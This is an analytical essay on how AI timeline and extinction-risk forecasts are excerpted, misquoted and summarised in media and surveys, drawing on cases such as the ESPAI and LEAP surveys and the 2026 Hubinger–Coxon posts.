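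The more-quoted sentences were longer, had more negative words and more contrast words such as "not" and "but", and used "I" more and "we" less. They did not have more superlatives. They also differed more from what the speaker had said in the previous turn, so people may be more likely to quote a sudden change of subject or tone. In an interview about AI, an unexpected date could have that effect, whether early or late.

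The more-quoted sentences contained more hedging words, which is the most surprising result for the theory that excerpts favour confidence. Tan and colleagues suggest that such words may signal a personal opinion in a debate, and not only uncertainty. The result may also not show that hedges survive quotation, because the researchers looked for hedges in the transcript and counted a sentence as quoted even if a newspaper printed only part of it. A journalist could have quoted only "by 2030" from a sentence that began with "perhaps". The dataset matches quotations to their original sentences, so someone could check how often this happened.

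The paired design would be easy to use on AI interviews, but the findings apply less well to them, because politicians rehearse their lines and newspaper journalists have professional reasons to quote accurately, which a freelancer paid by the view may not have. Given the 66% figure, causes other than wording, such as other news that week, could also have had a large influence.

### What negative words do to headlines

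Tan and colleagues could find only correlations because newspapers chose what to quote. The website Upworthy ran experiments from 2013 to 2015 in which it randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same story and counted the clicks. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed 12,448 of these tests, with nearly 54,000 headlines and 2.8 million clicks. In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one more negative word would raise it to about 1.42%.

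Matias (2024), who helped publish the Upworthy data, reports that visitors probably did not see headlines at random in 22% of the archive's tests, most likely because of a caching error. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without those tests and got nearly identical results. *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, a separate analysis of Upworthy's tests, also found that negative emotion words, longer headlines and the word "I" attract clicks, while "we" reduces them. These findings match the pattern in the debate quotations, so they are less likely to be peculiar to Upworthy.

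Among negative words, those associated with sadness raised the click rate, those associated with fear lowered it, and those associated with anger had no clear effect. This is evidence against the idea that frightening forecasts always attract more clicks. But sharing, unlike clicking, is public, and Robertson and colleagues suggest that fear and anger may matter more when people decide what to share. Sharing is also more likely than clicking to leave text that a crawler can find. Negative articles get more shares, according to *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*.

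One negative word makes a headline only 2.3% more likely to get a click. A headline would need about 18 of them to be 1.5 times as likely to get one, which is more words than an average Upworthy headline contains. But even a 2.3% advantage can determine the wording that every later reader sees if a site tests several headlines and then publishes only the winner. Upworthy's editors often wrote 25 headlines for a story and tested the most promising ones.

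This research is useful for studying AI forecasts because of its method, which holds the story constant and changes only the words. Its findings about negative words are a poor guide to which forecasts get more clicks. "AI will do most jobs by 2030" and "AI will do most jobs by 2060" contain the same number of negative words, so the Upworthy results give no reason to expect more clicks for either.

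### The missing experiment

A direct test would show people interview clips that differ only in the date the expert gives or in whether the expert hedges. An expert could record the same answer several times, changing only the date to 2028, 2040, 2060 or "never". An editor would then make two versions of each recording, one that includes "though I could easily be wrong" and one that doesn't. The researchers would randomly assign each viewer to one version.

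Researchers would need to test probabilities separately, using clips that all say "by 2030" but give a 10%, 50% or 90% chance, or no number. If they removed both the probability and "I could easily be wrong" at once, they could not tell whether viewers were responding to the changed forecast or to the expert's greater confidence.

The number of viewers needed depends on how much the date affects clicks. Suppose viewers click on these clips as often as Upworthy's visitors clicked on headlines. If changing the date had the same effect as adding one negative word to a headline, each version would need about 2.1 million viewers for a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If an early date made people 1.5 times as likely to click, about 5,500 viewers per version would be enough, so even a fairly small experiment could detect or rule out a preference as large as the one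 in the six-step example.

Researchers should run the experiment on a closed platform like the one D'Ignazi and colleagues built, because posting the clips publicly would add invented forecasts to the record they want to study. If clicks update the ranking, they would need many separate runs, because chance differences in early clicks can decide which clip rises. D'Ignazi and colleagues had only three runs for each topic and setting, too few for a significance test that counts each run as one observation.

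Clicks, likes and shares would show whether viewers prefer early dates, as in Record A, or both extremes, as in Record B. To study republication too, the researchers should ask viewers to describe the clip in a short post for somebody who hasn't seen it, and count how many posts include the date and how many include the hedge. A companion experiment could test the excerpting step by giving editors the full interview, again with the date varied at random, and paying them for every view their clip receives. If editors who heard "2028" cut the hedge more often than editors who heard "2040", early forecasts would start losing their hedges before any platform ranked them.

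## How AI forecasts have been clipped, quoted and summarised

Nobody has run that experiment, but anyone can compare a real AI forecast with excerpts from it. Such comparisons, for forecasts made between 2022 and 2026, show that people dropped conditions and time limits and sometimes named the wrong speaker. Not all of these changes made the forecast sound more extreme.

### Who chooses the clip

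Companies that want clips advertise on marketplaces such as Content Rewards and Vyro, according to Michigan Public. The buyer sets the subject and the rate per thousand views, and the clippers choose which passage to use. The highest rate in the article, $25, came from an AI startup that wanted clips about its product. The prediction market Polymarket offered 50 cents from a budget of $70,000, enough for 140 million views.

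The clipper who decides whether to keep a hedge may know little about the subject. Clippers working for Emrah Bayraktar, the organiser in Antwerp, are on average between 16 and 24 years old. Roy Lee, a co-founder of the AI startup Cluely, wrote that he had hired more than 700 clippers, and described the people who run clip accounts as "hungry Slovakian teenagers". Many viewers never hear the rest of the interview. Ed Elson, who co-hosts the podcast *Prof G Markets*, said that several strangers had told him they didn't listen to the podcast but loved his clips.

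In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had acquired TBPN, a technology talk show that broadcasts live for three hours every weekday and also publishes on X, YouTube and Instagram. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, put the price in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars. OpenAI promised that TBPN would continue to choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions, but also said that it wanted the team's help with OpenAI's communications and marketing. OpenAI benefits when people expect fast progress in AI, but the purchase is not evidence that the show now favours forecasts of fast progress.

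### "Half of AI researchers"

In 2023, several writers repeated the claim that half of AI researchers think AI has at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. The physicist Max Tegmark used it in an essay for Time magazine. The claim comes from the 2022 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a series of surveys run by AI Impacts.

The organisers contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences, in 2021, and 738 of them (17%) replied. On one version of the extinction question, 149 people gave a probability, which is 20% of those who replied and 3.5% of those contacted. Half of that group is about 75 people.

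The claim also left out part of the question, which covered human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second part includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. Someone who answered 10% might have assigned most of that probability to disempowerment.

The small sample of 149 is less of a problem than it looks. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which mainly concerns the similar 2023 survey, explains that the organisers give each respondent a random selection of questions so that the survey can cover more in total. In 2023, an average of 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. A random group of 149 has a margin of error of about plus or minus eight percentage points for a result near 50%, but its small size does not bias the result.

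Non-response is a bigger problem, because researchers decide for themselves whether to reply. If 17% of those contacted replied and half of them gave a probability of at least 10%, the share among everyone contacted could in principle be anywhere from 9% to 91%. Even if researchers with that view were only twice as likely to reply as the others, they would make up just a third of the people contacted.

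AI Impacts gives several reasons to think that the bias is small. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, and they could see only three pages, with extinction first mentioned on the third. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. The most persuasive evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They had no obvious reason to take part out of worry, yet their median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as the whole group's.

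This is a good defence of a median of 5%, but the claim people repeated is true only if the median is at least 10%. In 2023, only one of the four extinction questions had a median that high. An accurate one-sentence summary would be that the median respondent gave 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording.

Critics of the survey object to its questions as well as its sample. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told *Scientific American* ("AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks") that he read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. He thought many took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and for some, respondents had to assume that people will eventually build machines that outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, regretted taking part because the questions did not specify how AI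 would cause extinction. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that at least one survey should establish whether most AI researchers are concerned about the risk.

Dietterich refused to take part because of his opinion of the questions, and this kind of non-response could bias the result. AI Impacts knows of a few such cases. A tiny informal poll suggested that they might account for about 10% of non-respondents, but AI Impacts considers that unlikely.

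Scientific American left a hedge out of its headline, this time in the sceptics' favour. The headline says the survey "exaggerates" the risks, while the line beneath says only that the survey "may have been biased".

### The posts of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had done pretraining research at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies on X of "gambling with our lives". His post had more than 100 million views two days later (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*), over 110 million when Axios published *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, and 169 million by September 13 (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*).

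That post contains no date and no probability, so it is not a forecast. The forecasts came later in the thread. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, which tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human goals, replied that Coxon was correct. He wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger also said that he considers the risk from current models low and worries about future systems that improve themselves.

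Some outlets kept nearly all of this. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* has both "more than" and "in the next 10 years" in its headline. So does a short Chinese news item, TMTPost's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*. The TMTPost item also includes Hubinger's view of current models.

Other headlines made the forecast milder or vaguer. The headlines of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) and Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) left out the forecast's ten-year limit, though Slashdot included it in its first sentence, which it took from the BBC. A 10% risk with no time limit might be spread over centuries. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, changed "more than 10%" to "10%". Maxwell's opening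 sentence also added the condition "without proper safeguards", which is not in Hubinger's post. But the article reproduces the post in full, so readers can see the difference.

The worst distortion is the headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, published on a small news site. It attributes Hubinger's probability to Coxon and moves the end of the forecast period from 2036 to 2030. The date probably came from Coxon's phrase "by the end of the decade". If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% chance by the end of 2030 would imply about 22% over ten years, so the headline roughly doubles the forecast. The article itself correctly attributes the figure to Hubinger, but many people read only headlines. Paddo quotes Hubinger accurately in a post but writes "this decade" in its summary, a smaller version of the same mistake.

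Hubinger's remark about Anthropic's plans also lost its hedges. He wrote that the company does "not yet have a plan" to solve alignment for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and is "not clearly on track to". Stanciuc (2026) quotes these words exactly in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, one of the more careful articles, and identifies the 10% as a personal estimate. But Stanciuc's own paraphrase is that Anthropic "has no plan" and "is not on a path to finding one". Chen put "no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" in quotation marks, as if Hubinger had written it. Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, described Hubinger as Coxon's "boss", although Coxon worked on pretraining and Hubinger runs alignment science.

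An exact quotation can also mislead. Axios points out that 10% may be shorthand inside a laboratory for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while most people hear it as they would hear a 10% chance that their plane will crash. *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) argues that journalists take the number for an expert estimate because of Hubinger's job title, although no field has a record of predicting extinctions caused by AI. Even if a journalist quoted Hubinger's post in full, readers would still need to know how he arrived at the figure and how widely other researchers disagree.

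Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher and blogger, writes in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) that some of the most extreme views of risk were the ones that reached the public, and that he considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing. He gives no number, so anyone who compiles probabilities from that week will include Hubinger's but miss Lambert's view, just as the compilers of the old dataset of AI predictions missed Kapor's. Axios lists estimates from Geoffrey Hinton (10% to 20%), Elon Musk (as high as 20%) and Dario Amodei (25%), but none from a sceptic. Amodei's 25% is the chance that things go "really, really badly", which could mean something other than extinction.

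Whether Hubinger's forecast is extreme depends on what it is compared with. His figure is close to the ESPAI medians of 5% and 10%, but it covers only ten years, and most of the ESPAI questions had no such limit, so his forecast is higher than the percentages alone suggest.

The wording of Coxon's warning explains little of its reach. Jan Leike's post on resigning from OpenAI in May 2024 had a similar message about safety and got 6 million views, according to paddo, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got about 1 million. Paddo thinks Coxon's post spread 28 times as far as Leike's because senior colleagues publicly agreed with it. Lambert thinks the year's events had already made people more worried about AI, and that publicity also helped. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal, which appeared 18 minutes before the thread.

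### A survey report and its summary

Professional researchers also shorten their own work. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published the fifth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, the public and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). One question was about ForecastBench, which compares the accuracy of AI systems' forecasts with a result superforecasters achieved in 2024. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat that result by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. The institute's blog post called the superforecasters "the most bullish group".

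The company Good Judgment objected to that description. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* compares the blog post with a longer passage from the report on why respondents disagreed about what an AI victory would mean. Many thought AI does well on questions with plenty of data, such as those about weather, sport and finance, and struggles with geopolitics. Others thought the test's design favours AI, because many systems compete against a single human result that never changes. One respondent wrote that with enough attempts, some system would eventually pass "by chance".

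Repeated attempts can make a lucky win much more likely. Suppose a system slightly worse than the superforecasters has a 2% chance of beating their score by luck, and five such systems take the test every two weeks. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds within a year is about 93%. The true chance would be lower, because the systems answer many of the same questions and their results would be correlated. Still, a superforecaster could reasonably predict an early victory for AI while thinking that it would prove little.

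Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in playing down a victory for AI. Its complaint is only partly fair, because the blog post gave all three dates correctly and said the significance of the achievement was "debated". The post did leave out the reasons for the debate. Good Judgment quotes respondents who support its view without counting how many respondents agreed with them. The dispute is good evidence that the summary lost context, but weak evidence of how most superforecasters interpret their own forecast.

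Unlike the changes to Hubinger's post, this omission did not change the forecast. A researcher who checked only whether summaries preserve dates and probabilities would record the blog post as accurate. To notice the omission, they would also have to check whether readers can tell what the predicted event involves.

### A web page that kept both forecasts

Some publishers make it easy to recover what an expert said. On November 27, 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. The page, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), opens with both men's probabilities of an explosion in AI progress that produces systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at above 50%.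 Patel also includes Erdil's median date for full automation, 2040. The transcript is on the same page, so a crawler that saves the summary can also save the original words.

The transcript is useful because even Patel's summary isn't exact. Erdil said "10-20%", but Patel gave only the upper figure. Kokotajlo said that AI research was slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, but that this might happen in 2028 or 2029. In his introduction, Patel left out the later dates and described Kokotajlo as someone who "expects superintelligence next year".

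Patel began the recording by saying that Kokotajlo believed AI was "likely to kill us all within the next few years". Kokotajlo corrected him, saying he does not think everyone will probably be dead in a couple of years, but does think people will probably lose control of AI in that time unless AI companies slow down substantially. A clip of only Patel's opening would have attributed to Kokotajlo a forecast he rejects.

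### Whom journalists quote

Journalists choose whom to quote before they choose which sentence to quote. One often-repeated finding is that ten scholars take up 70% of the media space in stories about AI. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) describes those ten as the "most cited" AI scholars in the US and the UK. This is quite different from what the original study, the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, found.

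Researchers at the Reuters Institute took the 150 most cited academic AI experts in each country they studied and counted how often 114 news outlets mentioned them between 1980 and 2019. The ten scholars with the most news mentions received 76.9% of the sample's mentions in the UK and 70% in the US, while the ten with the most academic citations received only 7.5% and 3.6%. The researchers found no statistically significant relation between citations and mentions, so replacing "most mentioned" with "most cited" reverses one of the study's main results. "Media space" is also too broad a term, because the percentages are shares of the mentions of 150 selected academics, and an earlier count found that academics of all kinds made up only about 17% of the sources in British AI coverage.

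Even so, more than half of the scholars in each country had no news mentions, while the 16% of the sample with ties to industry received 64.8% of all mentions. Company press offices may partly explain that share, but companies also hire academics who are already famous, so the causation could run either way.

Journalists told researchers that they return to people who reliably give them quick, interesting quotes. Some admitted to reusing quotes from other outlets' articles. One reporter for a British tabloid described rewriting such material as close to stealing. Deduplication of training data can miss articles reworded in this way.

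A later analysis of the New York Times' AI coverage, published by Tech Policy Press, also found many industry voices, with 67% of the people quoted working in the commercial technology industry. Ryazanov and colleagues studied 5,846 articles published by 18 popular news sites in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. After the release, coverage of AI rose tenfold, focused more on experts and political leaders, and associated AI with danger more often.

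None of these studies counted forecasts. Fame alone does not shift the average forecast date in the record, so researchers would still have to match the people journalists quote with their forecasts, and check whether industry researchers give earlier dates than academics.

### Why cases cannot give a rate

People noticed the 10% claim and Hubinger's post because both spread widely, and Good Judgment wrote about the ForecastBench summary because it disliked what had been left out. People seldom rebut accurate excerpts. If 5% of excerpts distorted a forecast, but people were 20 times as likely to write about a distorted excerpt as about an accurate one, about half of the excerpts they discussed would be distorted. Someone relying on those discussions would think distortion was about ten times as common as it is.

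A collection of famous cases could also understate how often clips distort what experts said. There may be thousands of obscure, distorted clips that nobody has checked, and the collection would omit them all.

To measure the rate, researchers would have to choose interviews at random, without knowing which had produced popular clips, and list every forecast in them. They would then search for excerpts and record whether each one kept the speaker, event, date, probability and any condition. If about 10% of excerpts contained a serious error, a random sample of roughly 400 would estimate that share to within three percentage points, although researchers would need more if many excerpts came from the same few interviews. They should also record the direction of each error, since Maxwell's "10%" understated Hubinger's forecast and Chen's "by 2030" overstated it.

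## Expert surveys compared with public statements

Even if every excerpt were faithful to its source, the record could still be skewed, because experts who give interviews may think differently from those who don't. Researchers can check for this with surveys, the best available measure of expert opinion that doesn't depend on who speaks publicly.

### Surveys as a yardstick

The biases towards early dates in public statements should be weaker in surveys, because people answer whether or not they have anything striking to say. AI Impacts gives two other reasons to trust surveys more. Surveys are usually anonymous, so they do little to help people build a reputation for a particular view, and people are much more likely to answer a survey than to volunteer a prediction in public.

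Surveys can mislead too. The people who reply may differ from those who don't, a change in wording can move the answers by decades, and researchers have to decide who counts as an expert. Any gap between surveys and public statements could come from these problems as well as from a skewed record of those statements.

### The estimated gap

In 2015, AI Impacts very roughly estimated that the median predicted date is less than a decade earlier in public statements than in surveys. This seems to be the only direct measure of the gap. The group attributed the difference to publication bias, partly because its researchers knew of no other reason for surveys and statements to differ in optimism.

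The MIRI dataset contains only 41 statements from after 2000, so leaving out a few sceptics could move the median by years.

The comparison also counts each statement once, however many times other people repeated it, so it leaves out most of the process that could skew a training corpus. In the invented Record A, all ten experts stated their forecasts, and copying moved the median from 2040 to 2029. Counting each statement once would have found no bias there. "Less than a decade" is therefore an estimate of how far the forecasts of people who speak publicly differ from those of people who don't. The effect of repetition is additional, and nobody appears to have measured it.

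### One survey, two headlines

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2023 round of ESPAI, which 2,778 researchers answered that October. All of them had recently published in one of six leading AI venues. Their combined forecasts gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047 of machines that outperform humans at every task, which the survey calls "high-level machine intelligence". For the full automation of labour, the corresponding years were 2037 and 2116. Different respondents answered the two questions, the first of which was about tasks and the second about occupations.

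The forecasts for tasks and occupations are almost 70 years apart, and it's hard to see how both could be right. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what explains the gap. One possible cause is that people asked about occupations had to first consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Another is that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

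A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Half of the respondents named the year in which an event would become 50% likely, and the other half gave its probability within a fixed number of years, such as 20. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% point was about 2040 based on the first group's answers and about 2057 based on the second's. To get the published date of 2047, the researchers combined both groups by fitting a curve to each person's three answers and averaging the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement calls.

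Differences in question wording complicate any comparison between surveys and interviews. A podcast host usually asks when something will happen, which resembles the version of the survey question that produced 2040. If experts on podcasts gave a median of 2040 and someone compared it with the published 2047, the podcast forecasts would look seven years too early, even if nobody had selected or distorted them. The gap AI Impacts estimated, less than a decade, is about that size. Its estimate used older surveys, but the same difference in wording also moved the answers in the 2016 ESPAI, so wording could explain part of the gap.

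Survey results also depend on who responds. In all three rounds from 2016 to 2023, people with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than people with one from North America. A survey with more graduates of Asian universities would probably produce an earlier date even if no researcher had changed their mind.

Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Yet 68% thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Among these optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

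One editor could therefore write that AI researchers see an even chance of machines beating people at everything by 2047, and that up to half of them see a serious risk of extinction. Another could write that researchers don't expect machines to be able to do every job until the next century, and that most are optimistic. Both articles would be accurate. But if readers share the first one ten times as often, the record will be skewed toward it, and checking excerpts against their sources won't reveal the skew.

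### LEAP and the company leaders

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey, LEAP, meant to avoid some of these problems. Its 339 experts include computer scientists, economists, and people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. LEAP adds five or six questions each month, with written rules for deciding what happened. Experts who complete a full year earn $2,000 and can win prizes for accuracy, which gives them a small incentive not to exaggerate that a podcast guest lacks. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

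Non-response is still a problem. The organisers recruited experts from lists of 4,013 people, 280 of whom (7%) completed at least one survey. The panel also includes experts whom other invitees recommended. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI risk, made up 14% of the target group but 28% of respondents. Employees of top AI laboratories made up 18% of the target group but 8% of respondents.

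Murphy and colleagues correct for this by weighting responses. If ties to effective altruism were the only imbalance, they could count each respondent with such ties as half a person and each of the others as about 1.2. They actually adjust for several characteristics together, and the main results hardly change. This is reassuring, but weighting can't correct for differences between the members of a group who respond and those who don't. If the laboratory employees who expect AGI soonest are also too busy to answer surveys, their views will still be missing even if their colleagues are given more than double weight.

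LEAP's panel expects much slower progress than the heads of AI companies do. Amodei said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. In August, Elon Musk endorsed a post predicting that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. LEAP's median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in the US to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued.

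Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot compare the leaders' statements directly with LEAP's questions. Their summary also overstates the contrast. They write that laboratory leaders predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, but one of the four leaders they quote, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, said "maybe in the next five to 10 years", which is 2030 to 2035 counted from August 2025.

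The leaders differ from the panel in both who they are and the setting in which they spoke. They may know more about unreleased systems, they may benefit when investors expect fast progress, or journalists may quote them mainly when they give early dates. Working in the industry does not seem to explain the gap by itself, because the panel's industry employees gave much the same forecasts as its economists and computer scientists.

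A better test would compare each person's survey answers with the same person's public statements. LEAP could do this without naming anyone, since its panel includes 12 people from Time magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI, who presumably give interviews. If the dates they gave in public were earlier than those they gave in the survey, the speakers would be contributing to the skew. If the dates matched, any skew would have to come from whom the media quote and which quotations people repeat.

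### The 23% that was not a probability

The best-known LEAP result was misquoted for a time. Murphy and colleagues originally wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that by 2030 the world would most closely match a "rapid" scenario, in which AI writes prizewinning novels, outcompetes any software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. But the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each of three scenarios as the best match at the end of 2030, so the 23% is the predicted share of panelists who would choose the rapid scenario.

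A share of the vote can be very different from a probability. Someone who expects a candidate to get 45% of the votes in a two-way race may think the candidate has almost no chance of winning. Similarly, an expert who is nearly certain that most panelists will call progress "moderate" could still expect 23% of them to call it "rapid", and so answer 23%. That answer doesn't show how likely the expert thinks the rapid scenario is, so it is unclear whether the original sentence made the panel sound too bullish or too cautious.

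After readers raised the problem on an online forum in November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute rewrote the sentence to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. A commenter on *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* also objects that the "slow" scenario was already ambitious, comparing it with the forecast of an optimistic Wall Street analyst who did not expect general-purpose household robots until about 2035. Panelists who expected less progress than in the slow scenario had no option for that view.

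Unlike the ForecastBench summary that Good Judgment complained about, the original sentence misstated the forecast itself and came from the people who ran the survey. At least one other website still hosts the uncorrected first edition of the paper, so a web crawler could save both versions, and the old one contains nothing to indicate to a model which version is right.

### The 2026 update

Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the LEAP panel answered its first direct question about when AGI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported the results in June. AGI here means a commercial system that can beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists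 would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

The condition that AGI arrives at all is easily dropped, and one of the post's own headings gives 2050 as the median forecast without it. If AGI has an 80% chance of ever arriving, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it does, the chance of AGI by 2050 is only 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which would be some time in the late 2050s. This suggests that dropping the condition moves the forecast several years earlier, though the calculation is approximate because it combines medians from two questions.

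Expert opinion also changes over time. Nine months after LEAP's first survey, its organisers again asked how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of past technologies, on a scale where 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. ESPAI's date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047 between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, after barely moving in the previous six years. Since a crawl mixes pages from many years, a researcher should compare each forecast with a survey from about the same time. For example, a prediction of 2047 was 13 years earlier than the survey's date in 2022 but matched it a year later.

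### Who has been right so far

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of progress. Todd, a writer on AI and a LEAP panelist, concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI researchers underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In Todd's view, when company leaders promised something in six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have worked well. The table compares some of the forecasts with the results.

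| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 75% by the end of 2030 (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | 33% by the end of 2030 (median expert) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task, in human working time, that AI completes with 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (median expert) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
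| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he has a stake in this verdict. But he also grades his own forecasts and finds several of them too slow, and LEAP's organisers, the Forecasting Research Institute, agree with him about programming. Their *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the median expert as "substantially underestimating" progress. Soon after that survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the level the median expert had expected at the end of 2030. That is lower than Todd's 53%, but both figures are years ahead of the forecast.

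Some groups of forecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress, but others were close. In the survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was 40% and the result was 40.7%, although respondents underestimated the result of a cybersecurity test by 20 points. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* revisits the 32 milestones in the 2016 researcher survey, which covered a longer period, and judges that the experts got the pace "just right" overall.

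AI progress has been slower than some widely shared forecasts predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had described, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. At 75%, twelve months of progress in the scenario would take 16 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one hit and four misses among what it calls the loudest predictions. The misses include Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

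The Ledger is an anonymous site with only five settled cases, but its disagreement with Todd is partly about method. The Ledger counts a forecast as missed if the event hasn't happened by the predicted date, even if it happens a few months later. Todd considers how late the event was. If company leaders are usually right about what will happen but predict it six to 12 months too early, they will fail most of the Ledger's tests and still do well on Todd's.

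The accuracy of forecasts also depends on their subject. Most forecasters, Todd included, expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now, and so far they have been right. An earlier analysis of a forecasting tournament with cash prizes, published on the website of the funder Open Philanthropy, similarly found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. So early dates have recently been more accurate for capabilities than for mass unemployment, and a record full of both would be wrong mainly about unemployment.

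### Odds on a Millennium Prize Problem

Mathematics is the clearest case of experts being too cautious. According to Todd, more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems. LEAP's experts expected faster progress, and in 2025 their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of these problems by 2040. For 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives medians of 20.4% for experts and 20.5% for superforecasters.

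On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize Problem about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof by working with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, explains that it consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, after several independent programs had checked the statement and the proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). OpenAI had released a solution to another Millennium Prize Problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September.

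Williams's headline credits a mathematician, while Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) credits AI. The LEAP question covers both readings because it counts substantial help from AI.

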